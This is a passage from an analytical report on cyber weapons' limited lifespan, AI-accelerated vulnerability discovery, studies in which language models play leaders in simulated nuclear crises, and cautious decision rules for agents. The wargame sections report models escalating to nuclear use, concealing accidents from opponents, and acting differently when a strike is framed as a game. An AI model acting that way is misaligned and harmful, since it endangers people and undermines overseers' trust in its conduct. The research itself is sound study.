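In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets argues that cyber weapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because they can do harm only temporarily. How long they last depends on the flaw they exploit, their access to the target and their code, as well as on the attacker and the defender. He thinks this transitoriness benefits great powers, perhaps because they are best able to keep replacing weapons that no longer work. He also suggests that it may explain why states deploy cyber weapons less than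 espionage tools. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, that explanation holds only for weapons that stop working once used, because a weapon that decays while its owner waits gives the owner a reason to attack sooner.

### Forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first large war in which a major cyber power could use its full cyber capabilities. Kerr (2023) collects forecasts of how Russia would use them in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine*, a review for the American research organisation CNA. Most early tabletop exercises about an invasion began with overwhelming cyberattacks that disabled Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid. Russian hackers had caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 their NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world. Many experts thought that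 only peacetime restraint had prevented worse attacks. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London research institute, found it hard to see why Russia would send tanks when it had cheaper options, including a destructive cyber onslaught.

The earlier record supported these forecasts less than the famous cases suggested. CSIS counted 28 Russian cyber campaigns against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 and rated their severity from 0 to 10, where 10 means mass deaths. None scored above 5. Of 113 Russian campaigns against all rivals in those years, only one won a political concession. CSIS compares the forecasters to the air-power theorists of the 1930s. Both groups made a similar error by extrapolating from a few alarming attacks.

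Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk extrapolated from peacetime cyber operations. They predicted that Russia's would mostly cause low-level irritation, and that the main danger was damage to unintended targets. In *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Maschmeyer (2024) finds that this forecast largely held. He reasoned that hackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another, and that war leaves them little time. In this case, extrapolating from peacetime worked better than assuming that wartime operations would be very different.

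### What happened in the war

About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems belonging to the company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. It also cut off users elsewhere in Europe and affected 5,800 German wind turbines. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications but later agreed there was no information that the attack had harmed military communications. According to Maschmeyer, the troops could switch to other channels.

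In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, Bateman (2022) concludes that destructive and disruptive cyber attacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion, but that their number, impact and novelty fell sharply within weeks. Missiles and shells seem to have done many times more damage than cyber attacks to nearly every type of target that both could reach.

CSIS compared 47 Russian cyber campaigns between November 2021 and May 2022 with those of earlier years. Campaigns became 75 per cent more frequent but less severe on average, and the choice of targets did not change significantly. Only four of the 47 targeted the military. These figures cover only campaigns that were detected and publicly attributed to Russia, so CSIS has to assume that the rest were similar. Average severity could also have fallen because Russia added many small attacks while continuing the large ones.

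Ukraine's own count covers a longer period. SSSCIP's *War and Cyber* (2025), from the Ukrainian state service responsible for cyber defence, gives these figures:

| Year | Registered incidents | Critical or high-level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,350 | 403 | 30% |
| 2022 | 2,194 | 1,048 | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,543 | 367 | 14% |
| 2024 | 4,315 | 59 | 1% |

By this count, serious incidents became more common in the first year of the war, whereas CSIS found that average severity fell. CSIS groups incidents into campaigns and its data end in May 2022, so the two counts measure different things. Both show much more activity with little strategic effect, but a few serious incidents can still do great harm. SSSCIP also records a breach at a telecommunications company that cut off 25 million users for a week, and attacks on state registries that paralysed the work of about 15 million people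 for three weeks.

Kerr found that experts still disagreed about Russia's cyber operations after a year and a half of war, largely because they were answering different questions. Companies and officials who defended Ukrainian networks counted attacks and saw a relentless campaign, but outside analysts looked for effects on the battlefield and found few. The defenders also had secret information that the analysts lacked. As a result, two NATO intelligence officials called cyber operations Russia's biggest military success to date, while James Lewis of CSIS called cyberattacks overrated.

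### Weak weapon, good defence or poor planning

Evidence supports all three explanations, and a single attack can support more than one. In April 2022 Ukrainian responders disabled malware aimed at the power grid before it took effect. Experts cited by Kerr say it might have cut off electricity to two million people. The defence succeeded, but conventional bombing later shut down more than 40 per cent of the grid, so Russia had a more dependable way to do the same thing.

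Poor planning clearly contributed. Russia's leaders kept their plans secret and prepared for a short war, which left their hackers little time to prepare for a long one. The Viasat attack probably took more than a year to prepare, while most of the data-deleting programs that Russia used at the same time took a few weeks at most. Bateman thinks Russia could sustain a militarily useful rate of attacks for only weeks. The Viasat attack is a problem for this explanation, because it was well prepared and came at the ideal moment but still brought Russia little measurable advantage.

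Ukraine's defence was also unusually strong. Microsoft, Amazon and other companies helped, as did Western governments, and Ukraine moved important state data to the EU and the United States. Russia had used Ukraine as a test bed since 2014, and Maschmeyer sees a strong case that these years of attacks had trained the Ukrainian defenders. SSSCIP, the agency in charge of the defence, credits its own response teams, foreign partners and the resilience of Ukrainian society. It has a reason to stress the defence, but it concedes that serious incidents also fell because Russia shifted from disruption to espionage.

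Some analysts think Russia held back its best cyber weapons in case the war spread to the West. If so, the war provides little evidence about those weapons. Their view is hard to refute because nobody can observe a weapon held in reserve. But for weapons that could have helped in Ukraine, it becomes less plausible with each further year of heavy losses.

The four attacks that Maschmeyer treats as exceptions suggest that cyber weapons themselves have limits. One was the Viasat attack. Two others caused large outages at the telecommunications companies Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar, but both appear to have depended on access through an employee, who in the Ukrtelecom case was in territory occupied by Russian troops. The fourth, an attack on the power grid in September 2022, coincided with missile strikes, and Zhora said that investigators could not tell whether the cyberattack or the missiles had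 caused the outage.

Cyber weapons were probably a poor substitute for explosives in a long war, and good defence and bad planning probably made them weaker still. Bateman doubts that reversing even several of Russia's disadvantages would have made much difference. However, one war is not enough evidence to separate these causes. A better test would be a short operation by a well-prepared attacker against a weaker defence.

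### American operations in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since carried out several operations of roughly that kind. During the strike on Fordow and two other Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, a cyberattack disrupted Iranian air defences, according to US officials who spoke anonymously to The Record (2026, *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*). They said it helped prevent Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft. But Israel had already been bombing Iran for more than a week, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cyberattack contributed.

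The evidence from Venezuela is more mixed. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said a "certain expertise" had turned off the city's lights, and many reports described a cyberattack. The military's Cyber Command told Axios only that it was proud to support the operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). According to Airwars (2026), a group that monitors harm to civilians, Venezuela's state power company reported that an attack had severely damaged two substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes damage at a third. Specialists who reviewed the footage thought physical damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer said there was no widespread blackout and the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, which experts consider more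 typical of physical damage.

The grid was also failing long before the raid. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), notes that this makes deliberate effects hard to tell from ordinary breakdowns. She adds that bombing gives planners more certainty than a cyberattack. A large cyberattack, she writes, would also have risked exposing access that the United States might want afterwards for monitoring. In the model's terms, the access may have been more valuable for spying than as a weapon.

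A larger war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. General Caine said that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", as Matishak reported in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Iran still struck at American bases in four Gulf states. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* (2026), written in the first days of the war, Hurel suggests watching whether the conflict fits the pattern of Ukraine and Venezuela, where cyber effects seemed to matter most at the start, after attackers had had time to prepare.

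Nearly all the evidence for American success comes from American officials, who have more reason to announce successful attacks than failed ones. If their accounts are right, planning and the choice of target matter a great deal, and Russia's experience understates what a prepared attacker can do in a few hours. Erica Lonergan, a former director of a US government commission on cyber strategy, considers Iran and Venezuela ideal cases for such support and warns against drawing conclusions from them about a conflict with China.

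### AI and the lifetime of a secret flaw

A cyber weapon used to have a good chance of lasting for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which only 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws were independently rediscovered over three years. That implies a persistence, the probability that an unused weapon will still work later, close to 1. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more effort to find flaws would lower persistence, and that owners would then use their weapons sooner and over smaller stakes.

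AI has greatly increased that effort. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found an unknown flaw in 2024, and reports of such finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, found thousands, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*). Anyone keeping that flaw in reserve would have lost the use of it once users installed the patch.

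Keeping a flaw secret also gives less protection than it used to. Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before a public fix existed, though he knew only roughly what it was about (*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Google's security researchers found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reports Google's figure of almost 100 per cent growth in exploitation (*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

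This is what use-it-or-lose-it pressure would look like, but attackers may just have more flaws to exploit. Governments do not publish how long their secret flaws last, so there is no direct measure of persistence. Soon after the Mythos announcement, the forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raised the question of whether intelligence agencies would now hurry to use their stockpiles. There is no public evidence that they have.

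A cyber weapon still works after someone else finds the flaw it exploits, until the target installs the repair. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that faster discovery has not yet brought faster repair. Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year rises from 10 to 60 per cent. If the target always repairs known flaws promptly, persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and with the stakes and stealth used earlier, the best threshold drops from 4 to 1. If the target has only a one in three chance of making the repair in time, persistence falls from 0.97 to 0.8, and the threshold drops from 4 to 3. The pressure to use a weapon before it stops working is therefore strongest against the best-maintained targets, because neglected ones stay vulnerable for longer.

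AI can also help an attacker replace a lost weapon quickly. Like higher stealth, this lowers the threshold for using a weapon, because the attacker no longer has to go without one afterwards. The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that AI discovery will eventually favour defenders, once they have found and repaired most serious flaws, but predicts a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because repairs spread slowly. During that transition, owners of secret flaws have good reason to expect them to expire, and many targets are still open to attack.

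## AI models playing opponents in simulated crises

AI systems now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, but people still decide when to attack. In some future crisis, AI systems might make or shape most of the decisions on both sides. A first meeting between two such *AI powers* would have no precedent, and there would be no record of how the systems behave when the stakes are real. Even a good record could soon be out of date, because developers often replace their models. The New Guinea highlanders could learn something about strangers by inspecting their latrine because both sides had human bodies, but two AI systems would have no such common ground to help them understand each other.

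The nearest real case involved an AI adviser but no AI opponent. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A model's error can evidently reach commanders, but the episode does not show how two AI systems would treat each other, and the only evidence on that comes from simulations.

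### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other has 347 warheads and a much larger army.

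Each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it announces an intention and chooses an action that may differ from it. Both sides' actions take effect at the same time, so neither model can wait to see the other's.

The models choose from 30 options described only in words, each with a hidden value. Eight concessions have negative values, and returning to the starting line is zero. Conventional pressure runs from 3 to 100, nuclear signalling starts at 125, limited nuclear use is 450, a nuclear threat against cities is 850, and full strategic nuclear war is 1,000. Territory shifts towards the side that chose the higher value, and a lead of 5 points wins the game.

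Any action at 125 or above has a 5 to 15 per cent risk that an accident will push it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident is told it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none explicitly did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Forecasts that failed at the deadline

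Over the whole tournament, the models' forecasts were often close:

| Model | Average error (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These points are hard to interpret because the steps vary in size. An error of 85 covers most of the distance from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but is smaller than the step from limited nuclear use to a nuclear attack on a base in the opponent's homeland. Rare, large mistakes are also hard to see in an average. A model that missed by 50 points on 19 turns and by 600 on one would have an average error of about 78, lower than Claude's, but could lose the game because of that one turn.

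Nine of the simulated crisis games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight with deadlines.

Those percentages come from 1 of 6 appearances and 8 of 8, counting both sides of the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. If the kind of game made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. But the games also had different stories, and two of the four deadline stories practically encourage nuclear use. In one, the players read that survival requires "decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.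 The best evidence that the deadline mattered is a contest over mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold although the story never mentions nuclear weapons.

Its opponents had often read it well, and they went on predicting restraint:

| Game and turn | Forecast of GPT-5.2's action | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Mineral deposits, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear use (450) |
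| Territorial standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Nuclear threat against cities (850) |
| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: maximum conventional effort (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

In the standoff, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points, close to the 5 it needed, and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. In the game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 had mostly threatened more than it did for 18 turns. An observer who began with the Beta(1, 1) prior and counted those as 18 restrained turns would put the chance of a break from restraint on the next turn at 5 per cent. But on nearly all of those turns GPT-5.2 still had plenty of time to recover, and by turn 19 it had almost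 none. Its opponents needed to know how it would act with so little time left, which the earlier turns had barely tested.

The opponents knew about the deadlines and recognized the danger. Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Gemini wrote that "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike". Both still extrapolated confidently and forecast something milder than what happened. The fourth game is a less clear case of a deadline effect, since GPT-5.2 made its move with ten turns left, in a story where both sides expected an attack within hours.

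Payne reports the forecast errors for the tournament as a whole, so these games cannot show how much worse the average forecast became under a deadline. They were also among the most dramatic of the 21 games. But they do establish that a model can describe an opponent accurately, identify why the opponent might change, and still fail to use that information.

The models did not reliably act cautiously when they expressed doubt about their own judgement, either. In one game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened the other side's cities. In an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 noted that its awareness of uncertainty was not improving its predictions, then carried on as before.

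### What the 95 per cent means

Press coverage concentrated on one number, 95 per cent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, while the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to signalling. In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, also in 95 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the figure for tactical use as 20 of 21 games. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

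Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Axios' statement that all the models repeatedly used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations is therefore wrong, at least for GPT-5.2. These rates may also slightly overstate deliberate use, because they count every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are threats.

The tournament reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games accidents raised GPT-5.2's chosen action to 1,000, the value for full strategic war. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning in one game and, in the other, tactical strikes it described as strictly limited to military targets. Raising those strikes to 1,000 took a three-step accident, the largest the rules allow.

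### Why no model conceded

In about 650 choices, no model picked one of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting line, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Territory moves towards whichever side escalates further, so a model that concedes while its opponent does not will lose territory. Each side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and although destruction weakens both armies, it does not reduce the prize or the winner's score. No settlement leaves both sides better off than fighting, so the game has no bargaining range in Fearon's sense. A government that refused every concession in a real crisis would be passing up settlements that were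 not available to these models.

This also limits what we can learn from games between copies. Two copies of one model come closer to sharing a common prior than any two governments do, although Payne gave each side a different briefing. Claude's game against itself turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's ended after 40 turns with neither side far ahead. A shared starting point did not prevent war in Claude's game, but under the rules the two sides had nothing to agree on.

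Panda and Reddie, who hold that such games yield data only about models, not people, attribute the models' escalation to their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts in private meetings, which are absent from that data. Payne suggests that training on human ratings of a model's answers made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame that restraint. Panda and Reddie report nearly the opposite, saying that Payne links this training to escalation.

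Their main criticism is sound for wars between human governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study in which models play each other, likewise does not claim that they mirror leaders or states. To understand a crisis between AI powers, however, one would want to study the behaviour of the models themselves. The question is then whether a model would behave the same way in control of real forces as it does in a game.

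### Other rules, other results

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, came closest to repeating Payne's experiment, but at first got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute, set their own goals, and could describe any move in their own words. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

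League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation. Their games also lacked the goals in Payne's and let the models choose their moves freely, and they do not know which difference mattered. The two explanations are compatible, since a model told to win may turn to the strategies it has read most about.

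*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and other senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. It kept up this kind of pressure for five turns but never made a direct nuclear threat.

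The institute's instructions included a penalty for escalation, which is probably much of the reason its model stayed below open conflict. Payne's models escalated under rules that rewarded escalation, but the comparison is loose because the models, opponents and crises all differed. Experts on Russia who reviewed the institute model's moves found them more logical and measured than the Kremlin's usually are. The model also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell there.

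Human players can misjudge a restrained AI, as Claude and Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game about Taiwan in which an AI ran the American National Security Council. The Americans playing China moved more aggressively against it, apparently because it seemed to be trying to minimise confrontation.

Other work from 2024 is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested much older models. Rivera and colleagues put five models into wargames and found that all of them were prone to sudden and occasionally nuclear escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared players simulated by models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive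 than the experts.

Nobody has published a full repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models. Two studies from August 2026 put some newer models in nuclear crises, but asked for a single decision with no live opponent. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a ten-round contest, in which launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when it was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs from a level position in English, but only 17 per cent in Japanese. Newer models are therefore not uniformly more or less warlike, and changing the language can affect the launch rate as much as changing the model.

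In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates. They asked eight models for advice in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. But the advice was unstable. When the researchers put the same question to a model five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

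Such instability is a problem for any tournament of 21 games. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 85 per cent of the time. It will then give its usual answer five times in a row 44 per cent of the time, but 20 times in a row only 4 per cent of the time. One of Payne's longer games could easily go differently if repeated, so a single game for a given pair of models and story shows only one of many possible outcomes.

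### From a text game to a real first encounter

Like human wargames, text games are better at showing what can happen than how often it would happen. Payne's tournament shows that a model that has been restrained so far can stop being restrained, but how often this happens depends on the scoring, the story, the instructions and even the language. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames can stress-test AI agents that influence decisions, but cannot by themselves show that an agent is safe to use.

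Models may also behave differently when they take a situation for a game. Touchent found that several of the nine models tested, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic board game. A model controlling real weapons might refuse to use them, or its owner might have trained it not to refuse, and we cannot tell from the games which would be the case.

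Payne's crises were also more familiar than a first encounter would be, with familiar weapons and a Cold War setting that was well covered in the models' training data. Payne defends this choice by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so its history cannot have dictated their moves. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show what the models would do without any familiar history. Payne regards completely novel states as a test of a different question, which is the one a first encounter would raise.

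In Jensen and colleagues' study, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. The models seem to have drawn on what their training data said about the country. That data would contain nothing about a new AI power, so the models might rely on the reputation of whichever state it most resembled.

It would be even harder to check whether a simulated AI power was realistic. Experts on Russia could tell the George Mason organisers where ChatGPT's moves departed from Russia's usual behaviour because Russia has a long record, but nobody could do this for an opponent that has never faced a crisis.

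Unlike Pizarro and Atahualpa, a government whose rival used a publicly available AI model could play thousands of crises against a copy of it beforehand. It could test whether the model stops showing restraint under deadlines or other conditions. But the government would probably not know what instructions the rival had given its own copy, and in League and Dawson's games a single new instruction was followed by nuclear strikes.

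## How AI systems choose and forecast without precedent

Some of the models in the crisis games wrote that their own judgement was unreliable and then escalated anyway. They had no explicit rule for acting on that doubt. Researchers have designed agents with such a rule, so we can examine what an agent would give up if its caution were guaranteed.

### Agents built to expect the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that acts, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It starts with a very long list of possible models of the world, gives each a prior probability, and updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then keeps only the models that are most probable given the evidence, just enough for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, and applies the maxmin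 (worst-case) rule to them. An ordinary Bayesian agent would instead average over the whole list.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who could be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would collect. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

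Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a result about unprecedented events. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a twin of the true model that makes identical predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation can count against the twin before the event. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that would cause the event at once has a worst case of zero. The agent then does something else or hands the decision to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

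1 − (1 − β)/*w*

where *w* is the twin's prior probability. Suppose *w* is 2 per cent. At β = 0.999 the agent respects the precedent with a probability of at least 95 per cent, but at β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

The designers do not have to list the disasters they fear, which is a great advantage when the worst may be ones nobody has thought of. But the proof applies equally to good events, so an agent cautious enough to avoid a new kind of catastrophe would also avoid many new kinds of success unless the mentor acted first.

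The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar matters. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. However, it is guaranteed only to earn the mentor's level of reward, and only in the limit. In general, nobody could compute its decisions, and the proofs assume that the true model is on the list. The proofs also rely on the mentor to avoid disasters, but no mentor will have handled such a crisis before when two new nuclear states face their first.

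*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, aims to do without the assumption that the true model is on the list. It replaces a single prior with a set of probability distributions. The agent can still average over questions for which it has good reason to choose a prior, and it applies the worst case to the rest. Each distribution μ in the set comes with a scale λ and an offset *b*, and values a plan with payoff *f* at

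λE*μ*[*f*] + *b*

The offset stores the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out. It answers the earlier objection that someone following maxmin would plan to bet on "not red" in Ellsberg's urn, then switch to red on learning that the ball was not yellow. Let *q* be the chance of blue and ⅔ − *q* the chance of yellow. With the offset, she still counts the 100 she would have won on yellow. Staying with blue is worth 100*q* + 100(⅔ − *q*) ≈ 67 whatever *q* is, while switching to red is worth only about 33 in the worst case, so she keeps to her plan. However, her choice now depends on something that can no longer happen.

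Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine, one paying out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified. *Regret* is the difference between an agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

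| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious infra-Bayesian agent scores about 39 points lower than the Bayesian agent where nearly every world is safe, and 600 points higher where nearly every world is risky but the Bayesian agent expects nearly all to be safe. Going by these medians, which is a rough method, the infra-Bayesian agent is the better choice if the chance of being in the mostly risky setting is above about 6 per cent. But someone who could estimate that chance would have less need for infra-Bayesianism.

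In another of their experiments, one arm paid out between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and the other between 40 and 80, and the odds could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, and would keep choosing it even if the first kept paying out more often. As with Ellsberg's urn, this caution makes sense mainly when an opponent can change the odds. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm. The theory allows learning in other settings, and *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) derives upper and lower bounds on the regret.

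Worst-case rules can also make language models less useful. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, applied a worst-case rule and Bayesian averaging to models that tutor students or review scientific papers. The worst-case rule sometimes lowered quality by favouring generic answers, presumably because they are never badly wrong. Bayesian averaging tended to do better.

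### Choices when the odds are vague

Ordinary language models can still behave as if they disliked unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several small open models a choice between betting on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and betting on one with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most of them chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. This is weak evidence of general caution, because Ellsberg's urns are a textbook example that was probably in the models' training data. The preference was also easy to shift, as steering the models towards sadness moved two of them closer to neutrality.

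Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured how closely two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed Savage's theory. The models chose among insurance claims to investigate and among urn gambles with varying degrees of ambiguity. They made about 300 choices at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Helzner assumed that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × its expected utility). When α is zero, the model chooses at random, and when α is very high, it almost always picks the option it estimates to be best.

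On the gambles, GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If one of two gambles is better by 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, the model would choose it 90 per cent of the time with an α of 110 and 74 per cent of the time with an α of 52. GPT-4o also became less consistent on the insurance claims. Claude's results showed no clear trend on either task, but the study could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's on the insurance claims.

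A high α does not mean that a model handles ambiguity well. Helzner points out that a model that avoids ambiguous gambles looks just like one that expects them to turn out badly and maximises expected utility on that basis. The method cannot distinguish the two, so it does not test for ambiguity aversion.

Intelligence reports often give probabilities in words, which adds another source of vagueness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, measured how seven models interpreted 14 such expressions by having each model choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words. People in an earlier study put "likely" at 80 per cent. The models' choices implied 65 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, 50 for GPT-5-Mini and 46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

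The differences were larger for weaker words. People took "possible" to mean a 60 per cent chance, but GPT-5-Mini usually chose a stated 5 per cent chance of winning over a prize it was "possible" to win. Gemini chose the 5 per cent chance even over a prize it was "somewhat likely" to win, a phrase people put at 70 per cent. These two cases are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that the models' interpretations are broadly similar to people's. The models may have treated the words as very low odds, or they may have avoided any chance stated without a number.

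Wang and colleagues then had five of the models choose between 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, first with numbers and then with words instead. The change in wording affected how heavily the models seemed to weigh losses. For Qwen2.5-32B, a loss counted 1.2 times as much as an equal gain when the odds were numerical, and 2.0 times as much when words described the riskier option.

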